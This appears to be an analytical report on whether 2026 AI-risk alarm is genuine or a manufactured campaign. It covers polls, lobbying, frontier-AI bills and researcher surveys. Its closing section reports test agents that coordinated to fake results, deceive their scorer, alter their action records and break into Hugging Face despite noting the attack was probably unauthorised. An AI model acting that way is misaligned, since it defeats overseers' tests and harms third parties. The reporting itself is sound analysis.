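This comparison is of limited use, because the September warnings were news everywhere and several groups that worry about AI risk are based in Britain. A Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 is a better check, since it came before the uproar and included countries with much smaller AI safety movements. Half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in the United States, and Brazil and Greece were only two or three points behind. American donors can't have done much to cause the concern in those countries. But only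 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, so the technology doesn't automatically make people worry either.

People in very different political systems also dislike the idea of machines that kill on their own. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and Finland, about six military uses of AI in January 2026. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Campaigners have opposed such weapons internationally for years, so the unease may not be spontaneous, but it is hard to attribute to the American dispute over frontier labs.

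Surprisingly, people who thought AI was riskier were more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them consider it strategically necessary. Trump's voters seem to reason similarly. Irta Fax reports that almost half of them thought America shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Frightening the public may therefore not produce support for a slowdown.

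### How much could messaging explain?

Even if the pause letter, the extinction statement and the coverage of them caused the entire rise in Pew's series between 2022 and 2023, they would account for 14 of the 52 points in 2026, or just over a quarter. Their real share is probably much smaller, because ChatGPT arrived at the same time. People who warn about extinction have contributed even less to worry about electricity bills, because they mostly talk about other subjects.

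The jump in salience in September is different, because nothing happened to most people's jobs or bills that week. The most likely cause is the news about Coxon and then Amodei, and in that sense messaging may explain nearly all of the jump. But a resignation that millions of people read about is not the same as a paid campaign, and polls can't show how much of the attention came from the efforts of Coxon's friends and publicists and how much his story would have got anyway.

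Better data would not be hard to collect. Blue Rose's weekly rankings for October and November would show whether the jump lasted, if the firm kept the question the same. Interviewing the same people several times would show who changed their minds and what they had seen between interviews. The Future of Life Institute could show its advertisements in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then survey both, which would also show its donors whether the advertisements were worth the money. Researchers could test whether sponsorship matters by showing people the same warning from an independent scientist, a lab's chief executive, and an influencer who does or doesn't disclose being paid.

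## Who presses governments for restraint, and over what?

Most of the organised pressure on governments to restrain AI has little to do with extinction. Residents oppose data centres, unions oppose software that can fire people, and parents want limits on chatbots for children. Pressure over loss of control comes mainly from AI safety nonprofits and, since July 2026, from more than a thousand employees of the frontier labs. The groups that oppose data centres and those that fear AI have mostly different members, funding and demands, though Trump treats them as a single campaign.

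### Residents, unions and parents

Opponents of data centres have had the most visible effect. *Beyond PUE* (2026), a proposal for auditing what data centres take from their surroundings, cites an estimate that local opposition helped delay or cancel $156 billion of US projects in 2025. Some of those projects might have failed anyway for lack of power or customers. In April 2026 Champaign County, Illinois, stopped new data centres for a year because residents worried about energy and water.

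Opponents of data centres have mostly local reasons. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) grouped Reddit posts against data centres by theme. In one typical post, a user compared an 800-megawatt site to a new city that would use nearly five times as much power as all the local homes, businesses and public buildings combined. Another user asked why a Canadian province wanted a 400-megawatt data centre when it was warning residents about rolling blackouts. About 13% of the posts were about political opposition, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause in construction. None of these themes is about AI escaping control. Reddit users aren't typical of the people who attend planning meetings, but those meetings are also about land, water and power.

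Unions, which are funded by their members' dues, mostly want to limit what employers do with AI. In 2025 the California Labor Federation backed a bill to stop employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it. Parents' groups and state attorneys general concentrate on chatbots. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for products that harmed children. Three months earlier, 40 attorneys general had asked Congress not to ban state AI laws.

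Religious leaders are more likely to talk about humanity's survival. Some signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, along with five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures in total.

| Who presses | What they want restrained | Main source of money | About existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
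| Residents' groups | Data centres nearby | Small donations | Rarely |
| Unions | Automated dismissal, replacement of workers | Members' dues | Rarely |
| Parents' groups | Chatbots for children | Mixed; the Future of Life Institute's advertisements feature a bereaved mother | Rarely |
| State attorneys general | Chatbots for children, federal bans on state laws | Taxpayers | Rarely |
| Religious leaders | Superintelligence, autonomous weapons | Their congregations | Partly |
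| AI safety nonprofits | Frontier training | A few rich donors | Mostly |
| Lab employees | The pace of automated AI research, some military uses | Their own pay and shares; nonprofits help organise | Partly |

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. *Pacing the Frontier* named no speed limit and did not require any lab to stop anything. The Stanford Review describes it as a call for the government to slow AI development, which is a stronger request than the one the signers made.

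The signers gave three reasons: the labs think they may be close to automating AI research, progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and no company or country wants to slow down alone.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that evening, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Many signers were senior. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The Decoder reports that the signers, whom Guidelight and Encode AI helped organise, disagreed with one another in their published comments. Only 70 people had left a comment by the first evening, so it is hard to know what the rest had in mind.

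OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter. People who take AI risk seriously see this as corroboration, because the companies know the technology best and have a lot to lose from a slowdown. The Stanford Review saw the letter as part of an orchestrated campaign, and on that view the companies' support makes it look more planned and less like a staff revolt.

I think both sides make too much of the endorsement. It committed the companies to almost nothing, since they agreed only that somebody should develop tools. A company that sincerely feared losing control would have endorsed the letter, and so would one that only wanted to look responsible. Anyone who treats the endorsement as proof of a scheme should also treat opposition as evidence against one, but the accusers rarely mention that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024.

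The individual signatures are slightly better evidence. Zhao signed, but the following month his employer's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped to stop an industry self-regulator. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that two OpenAI employees gave $205,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, which supported Alex Bores for Congress while their company's president was funding the campaign against him. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores another $86,000 directly.

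Anthropic and its employees are on the same side. Transformer counts $40 million from Anthropic to Public First Action and $5.29 million from Anthropic employees to various AI-related political groups and candidates. An accuser could fairly say these employees are advancing their employer's policy. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* adds that a direct gift is worth more to a candidate than the same sum spent by a super PAC, because the campaign can use it for staff and rallies as well as advertisements.

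Lab employees organise over current issues as well as future danger. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees at the two companies signed an earlier letter urging their employers to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

### From incident to bill

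Congress looks suspiciously quick in the Stanford Review's timeline, which puts two House bills on frontier AI two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Review says Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the first member of Congress to draft a bill in direct response to the attack.

Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted text of Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. Unless Lieu knew about the attack before the public did, he already had the bill and used the news to announce it.

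The act would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Lieu's co-sponsor is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In early August, Lieu said that further hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026)).

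The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, has an even longer history. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a discussion draft of a broader law by 2 June. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, connects that draft to an Illinois bill, SB 315, which also required outside audits. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, says the FRONTIER Act came out of the same framework. The act has three sponsors from each party.

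Under the act, licensed independent organisations would assess large developers every six months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But BillTrack50 notes that the act would override state laws on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, while leaving states free to protect consumers and children. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

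In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described how people who want a law write it, wait for an event that makes the public care about the problem, and then present the law as the solution. Gun control advocates and airline safety campaigners do the same. Having a bill ready is no evidence that anyone arranged or exaggerated the event.

The Review also cites campaign contributions as evidence, saying Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign committee and second among contributors to Lieu's. But Citation Needed's tracker of technology money in politics lists only about $39,000 for Obernolte from six companies, including Anthropic, and their executives. American Mission, the Republican arm of the network that wants light regulation, spent $400,130 to support him, roughly ten times as much. Shortly before the election, the tracker showed no spending by AI-focused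 political committees on Lieu's 2026 race.

The FRONTIER Act's audits are the sort of rule Anthropic's allies want, while American Mission's network has long wanted Congress to override state laws, so anyone claiming that donors bought the act would have to say which donors. Obernolte also wanted Congress to override state laws. Accountable.US's *Cruz, Obernolte Have Accepted Major Donations from Big Tech* criticised him in 2025 for backing a ban on state AI laws, a position that makes him unlikely to be part of a plot to slow the industry. He and Lieu had led a House task force on AI since February 2024, and the Revolving Door Project says an industry group praised the task force's report.

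On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and six days later Obernolte, Lieu and two colleagues asked the department to explain its legal authority (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026)). Their request does look like a favour to Anthropic, but Lieu later cited the controls as a reason for his bill, which would give the government a more direct way to shut down the company's models. When he announced the bill in July, he said the department had needed to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut the two models down.

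### What moves legislators

Political scientists have begun to study why legislators support AI rules. The most detailed study is *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff. They emailed all 7,355 state legislators in their database around the end of 2021 and got 129 replies from 44 states. They also followed four AI rules through committee hearings, testimony and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

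In a survey conducted before ChatGPT existed, 65% of the legislators who responded preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about methods, with two-thirds of Democrats wanting formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Fewer than 2% of legislators responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI, so the differences between parties are probably more reliable than the overall levels.

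In the case studies, how a bill's supporters described the problem affected who voted for it. In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. When supporters argued that the software might be racially biased, some Republicans objected. The supporters then talked about transparency and dropped a requirement to prove the software free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

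One of its strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, which represents an industry that this software could put out of business. Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" fits this case very well, but the bootleggers were not AI companies. Any industry that AI threatens has a reason to support restraint, and people who look only for AI labs behind a rule will miss these other industries.

In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed or tried to weaken a Colorado bill on AI in insurance, while twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and more Republicans voted yes. Jacobson and colleagues think academics can make a bill look less partisan, but the subject may matter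 as much, because many conservatives dislike government surveillance.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) looks at legislators' incentives more directly, partly through a simulation in which politicians weigh re-election, their party, the economy, national security and safety. Safety is seldom the most important. The researchers also scored eleven real measures by how much the public cared and how much they would cost industry. All three measures that the public cared about and that would cost industry little became policy. Experts favoured five that the public cared little about and that would cost industry a lot, and four of those mostly failed. Eleven measures are too few to prove much, and the scores involve judgement, but the result suggests that a requirement to keep an off switch has a better chance of becoming policy than a limit on training, regardless of which one experts consider more valuable.

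*Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by state AI committees and found that they discussed risks in far less depth than benefits. We would expect the opposite if campaigners were setting state legislators' agenda.

### Are data centres and AI fears one campaign?

Trump's claim has some basis. Sanders wants to halt data-centre construction and has also warned about losing control of AI. A national halt would slow frontier training whatever its supporters' reasons, so someone who fears superintelligence might well join a campaign about electricity bills. One could test whether this happens by comparing the membership, donors and mailing lists of local groups with those of AI safety organisations.

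The available information about the members suggests limited overlap. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) reports that Republicans lead 55% of the opposition to data centres. They are unlikely to be the climate campaigners Trump has in mind. The letter's signers, meanwhile, work for companies that need more data centres. Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?* notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on growth that is impossible without new data centres.

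Local groups are also funded differently. The Insider, summarising *The Washington Post*, reports that residents fighting Google in Oklahoma and xAI in Tennessee say they pay for their lawsuits with small donations collected at barbecues and door to door. Nobody has shown that Coefficient Giving or Tallinn funds such groups.

Local opposition to data centres also began well before the warnings of September 2026. In Blaze Media's *Is this how we beat China?* (2025), a conservative writer complained that data centres drained aquifers, were as loud as a leaf blower that never stops, and served "rich men north of Richmond". He also worried about what a "data god" might control, so one person can hold both fears, but most of his argument was about land, water and local power.

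The demands can conflict. A residents' group may be satisfied if a company builds its data centre in the next county or another country. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should keep AI chips in a few large data centres so that officials can monitor them. Local bans that scattered chips across many smaller sites, or drove them abroad, would make monitoring harder.

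### Did China pay for it?

Some officials and investors say the opposition to data centres is foreign-backed. In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money", and a guest on the podcast Sacks co-hosts said the opposition was starting to feel like a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in an enormous data centre in Utah, claimed his staff had found two "cells" there working for the Chinese government. KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) points out that many people who promote the theory have investments in AI.

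O'Leary also spoke of a resistance fund worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but according to The Insider, his own team could identify only tens of thousands of dollars in possible foreign funding. Several think tanks close to Trump and the technology industry have published reports on a coordinated foreign campaign, but their evidence consists of grants from progressive foreign donors to American environmental groups. Those groups deny the accusation. Even if the grants are real, money from a European foundation that opposes coal is not evidence that the Chinese government is involved.

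There was at least one Chinese operation. In June, OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese firm for provincial governments, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres while posing as Americans. The posts attracted little attention. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said it was "not a case of an influence operation creating a debate". OpenAI's assessment is more convincing because the company wants data centres built and so had a strong motive to exaggerate the operation's importance.

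Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and two of Trump's advisers, including Sacks, for a briefing on whether there was evidence of Chinese influence. That is a reasonable question, but many conservatives have resented the suggestion. *Data Center Gaslighting* (Dragu, 2026), an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, called the opposition real and the accusation gaslighting.

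The administration went further in September. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, reports that the Justice Department told citizens and noncitizens they risked prosecution if they furthered a foreign power's goals in any public activity, including demonstrations, without notifying the government. The Foreign Agents Registration Act wouldn't normally cover someone who opposes a data centre for her own reasons, even if her opposition also serves China's interests. But she may not know that without legal advice, and might stay away from the next protest.

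### How much of the pressure is about extinction?

The partial counts suggest that existential risk accounts for a small part of the pressure on governments. No dataset covers all of that pressure, so any single percentage would be a guess.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the witnesses at six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. People who warn of catastrophe got a lot of time at two of them. Amodei testified at one. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the other, alongside Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote DAIR's reply to the pause letter. Other hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes. Senators choose their witnesses, so the lists show whom they wanted to hear as well as who was pressing them.

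*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments outside the United States. A first search found 19,411 speeches (1.3%) that might be about AI, and more than a quarter of those (5,317) concerned AI and work. The researchers did not count speeches about extinction.

The laws that pass are also usually about something other than catastrophe. None of the four state measures that Jacobson and colleagues studied dealt with it. A selective list of federal AI bills from the law firm Steptoe (2026), updated in August, included only one under enacted legislation, a 2025 law against non-consensual sexual images, including deepfakes.

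Even supporters of the Kill Switch Act seldom mention extinction. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes representatives of five advocacy groups that campaign for AI safeguards. Only Connor Leahy of ControlAI mentioned human extinction. The others talked about national security, catastrophic harm and the commercial value of good safeguards. They may have avoided the word because they thought it would put legislators off, so its absence doesn't show that they aren't worried about extinction.

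The answer also depends on whether one counts people, bills or money. Probably only a small minority of the people who attend meetings or sign petitions about AI do so because they worry about human extinction. Loss of control is a central concern in bills about frontier models. The share of money that goes to existential risk is probably somewhere in between, because a few donors who worry about it give far more than any residents' group can raise.

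### What could weaken the pressure

Barnett, whose institute wants strict limits on AI, examines what would leave governments unable to restrain it even if they wanted to. He analyses possible obstacles rather than past cases. Much of his paper is about chips and verification, but he also lists political conditions.

Dependence on AI is one source of pressure against restraint. As businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, what they would lose through restraint becomes easier to see than the danger, and investors who have paid for data centres will expect progress to continue. People may also grow attached to AI companions or hope for medical breakthroughs. Barnett thinks this dependence would be difficult to reverse. He thinks the growing political influence of AI companies would be easier to reverse, though he expects them to lobby harder and perhaps to use their own systems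 to persuade the public.

Governments are unlikely to accept long-term restraint unless they can check that their rivals are complying. A war between the United States and China would make even basic talks impossible. Barnett notes that the Americans and Soviets accepted intrusive nuclear inspections even though they distrusted each other.

He also thinks job losses and misuse could turn people against AI, offsetting its popularity. If he is right, unions and parents who never mention the risk of extinction could make it easier for a government to act on that risk.

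Campaigns against data centres will probably become less useful for this purpose. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years. At the fastest rate, it would take less than one chip, so a county board could not prevent the training by blocking a data centre.

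## Do the people who warn believe it, and would a motive make them wrong?

Most of the people who warn that AI could be catastrophic seem to mean it. Some said so before they could profit from it, others gave up money to say it, and hundreds of researchers have said much the same in surveys. It is harder to tell what the companies believe from what they do. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it doesn't believe it, so judging how dangerous AI is requires other evidence, such as the records of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

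### Before there was money in it

The fear of losing control of intelligent machines is almost as old as the computer. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a stationician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design even cleverer ones. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Good was optimistic about this only if people could control the machine. So the worry was not invented to sell shares, though we can infer little from this about the people who repeat it now.

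Sam Altman is a better test, because he runs a company that sells AI. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and had decided it almost certainly wasn't. He thought that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world, with "startup-like compensation" for the staff. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

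Emails are usually more candid than press releases, but Altman had a reason to sound worried in this one. He was writing to Musk, a rich man who was already warning the public about AI and whose help he wanted. Musk made a version of the hoax claim in his 2024 complaint, where he accused Altman of "preying on" his concern about the dangers. An email in which Altman admitted to pretending would have helped Musk's case, but none seems to have become public.

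The founders' other emails are more about who would control AI than about extinction. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's fear of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, wrote that Musk was worried DeepMind's Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. The founders also discussed how to organise the business. In November 2015 Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, according to an email that OpenAI released to embarrass him.

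The emails suggest that the founders really expected AI to become dangerously powerful and wanted to be the ones who built it. People often want to control something because they are afraid of it, though accusers tend to assume that the founders' wish to build AI shows their fear was faked.

### People who gave something up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition, but he couldn't have known it would. Someone who was only pretending to be worried would have signed. Coxon also gave up shares by leaving before they vested, and whatever help he had with publicity doesn't change that.

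Geoffrey Hinton gave up less when he left Google in 2023, since he was 75 and already famous, but he had little to gain from frightening people about his life's work. Yoshua Bengio has spent his career at a university. The Free Press Journal reports that Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, resigned in September 2026 because he thought humanity might be running out of time.

Most worried employees have not resigned. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises them in Czech. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave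 if he didn't think his work reduced it. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says safety staff are overrepresented. It had published 12 of 22 interviews. They show that some insiders are very worried, but not how many. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026)). If he is right, this is the opposite of what the salesmanship accusation predicts, but we have only his word for what they say in private.

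### What researchers tell surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. The survey asked about half of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

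AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. About half of the respondents gave at least 10%, about a quarter gave at least 25%, and another quarter gave 1% or less. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything.

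Only a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a small survey at Harvard, shows how much self-selection can matter. It put nearly the same question to people who had come to hear about AI risk, and their median answer before the event was around 50%. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field.

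The low response rate matters less than it seems for testing the hoax claim. Even if nobody who ignored the invitation sees any danger, about 760 published AI researchers, or 4% of those invited, put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. Staff of frontier labs are probably underrepresented, so most of the 760 had no shares to promote. They also answered almost two years before the alarm of September 2026. AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy, but a funder can't easily get hundreds of strangers to lie on a questionnaire.

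The same survey is much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. These are nearly the same event, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents were guessing, and they were probably guessing about extinction too.

Other surveys measure something milder. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But a loss of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina cost, was enough to count as catastrophic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a November survey in which over half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier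 development, which people can want without expecting anyone to die.

### What the companies have done

Warnings are easy to issue, so what a company gives up is better evidence of what it believes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, and the company said it would also pause other training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

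These decisions must have been expensive, and they are hard to explain if OpenAI thinks the danger is imaginary. But a company can withhold a product that may break into its customers' computers without believing in human extinction, much as carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes. The pauses show that OpenAI takes misbehaving models seriously, but not that it believes in the greater dangers its leaders have described in public.

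OpenAI also began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the big training run. thezvi reports that Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place on a widely used index of model ability.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported, it dropped that promise and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

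Accusers say that people who believed their own warnings would stop building AI. The labs answer that their competitors would carry on and get there first, as Altman told Musk in 2015, though Irving told Reuters that labs exaggerate this coordination problem and could stop on their own. Continued racing doesn't show whether the labs are sincere, because someone who sincerely believes this argument will keep building, and so will someone who is lying about the danger. Anthropic's changed pledge is better evidence. A promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until it may have to keep it, and Anthropic gave up its promise while its rivals were close behind. This shows that the company cares more about keeping up than it had previously claimed, though not that it disbelieves in the danger.

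### When a belief pays

A more sophisticated accuser grants that the labs are sincere but says that money shaped their beliefs. Experiments support the general idea that self-interest can shape sincere beliefs. In a 1995 study, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the evidence from a real motorcycle accident. One played the injured man and the other the driver he was suing. Each then privately predicted how much the judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants' when participants learned their roles before reading the evidence, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterwards.

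This is why it matters when somebody started worrying. A researcher who feared AI before joining a lab resembles the people who read the case before getting their roles. Someone who became worried only after getting shares resembles those who got their roles first, and we should trust his judgement less even if he is sincere.

It is more profitable for a lab to believe that AI is dangerous enough to need careful people in charge, that its own people are the careful ones, and that they can manage the danger if they keep building, than to believe that AI will kill everyone. Altman's reasoning in 2015 was already convenient in this way. So the accusation that labs have a financial motive weakens their case for continuing more than it weakens their warnings, and someone who accepts it should be more worried about what the labs are doing.

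The question of motive also applies to people who see little danger. An investor in AI start-ups or a seller of chips has a financial incentive to find the sceptics' arguments persuasive.

### Does it matter why someone says it?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but other chemists could check this one, and benzene does have a ring structure.

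A motive does matter when we have to take somebody's word. Suppose a risk has a 50% chance of being serious, and a fairly honest expert would warn about it 90% of the time if it is serious and 30% of the time if it isn't. Out of 200 such risks, the expert would warn about 90 of the 100 serious ones and 30 of the other 100. So 90 of the 120 warnings would be justified, and hearing one should raise our estimate from 50% to 75%.

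Now suppose we learn that the expert is paid to frighten people and would warn 90% of the time whether or not there is danger. There would be 90 true warnings and 90 false ones, so our estimate should go back to 50%. Proof of such a motive makes the warning uninformative, but it isn't evidence of safety. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger, and few people would do that.

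| Speaker | Warns if the risk is serious | Warns if it isn't | Estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly honest | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Paid to warn regardless | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Equally likely to be either | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Loses money by warning | 30% | 3% | 91% |

The third row is the most common situation, because we rarely know for certain that someone has been bought. Suspicion should make us give the warning less weight, but not ignore it. The last row shows why Kokotajlo's refusal to sign matters more than a chief executive's essay.

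A warning from a second fairly honest expert raises the estimate from 75% to 90% if the two reached their conclusions independently, but leaves it at 75% if the second only repeats the first. The 1,300 lab employees who signed the July letter talk to one another and read the same things, so their signatures are not 1,300 independent pieces of evidence.

A reader's estimate of the danger after a warning should also depend on their estimate before it. A reader who began at 1% should be at only about 3% after the honest expert's warning. Two people can therefore trust the same expert equally and still disagree widely about how likely the danger is.

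Motives also matter when the speaker decides which evidence we see. Nobody outside a lab knows how many alarming or reassuring test results it left unpublished, and the remedy is to let outsiders run the tests.

People who worry about AI commit the genetic fallacy too. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) promises in its introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", and it sorts sceptics by the kind of mistake they are supposedly making. It later takes the better approach of conceding that it can't in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

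### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack in July 2026 left messages, logs and damaged systems, so there is more evidence for it than anyone's word. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see whether its models could break into software. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access and no permitted way to talk to one another. OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

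Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

All the agents could install software from the same internal store. On 8 July one of them got stuck and left a request for help there for the others to read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they organised projects to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments.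 Others looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful small-scale fakery.

On 11 July the agents started breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 of them took part. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued. They gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about.

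The companies that reported the Hugging Face breach had different interests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent before it knew whose agent it was. OpenAI might benefit from looking powerful, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it had to admit missing several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A company inventing a story to impress investors would probably leave out that admission.

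Several steps in the argument about loss of control are now less speculative. Nobody told the agents to gather passwords, recruit one another or hide what they were doing, but all of this helped them towards their goal of passing a test. The attack doesn't show that AI systems want power for its own sake or could stop people from switching them off. The agents often got in each other's way, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and so does one of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader can accept the logs without accepting that interpretation.

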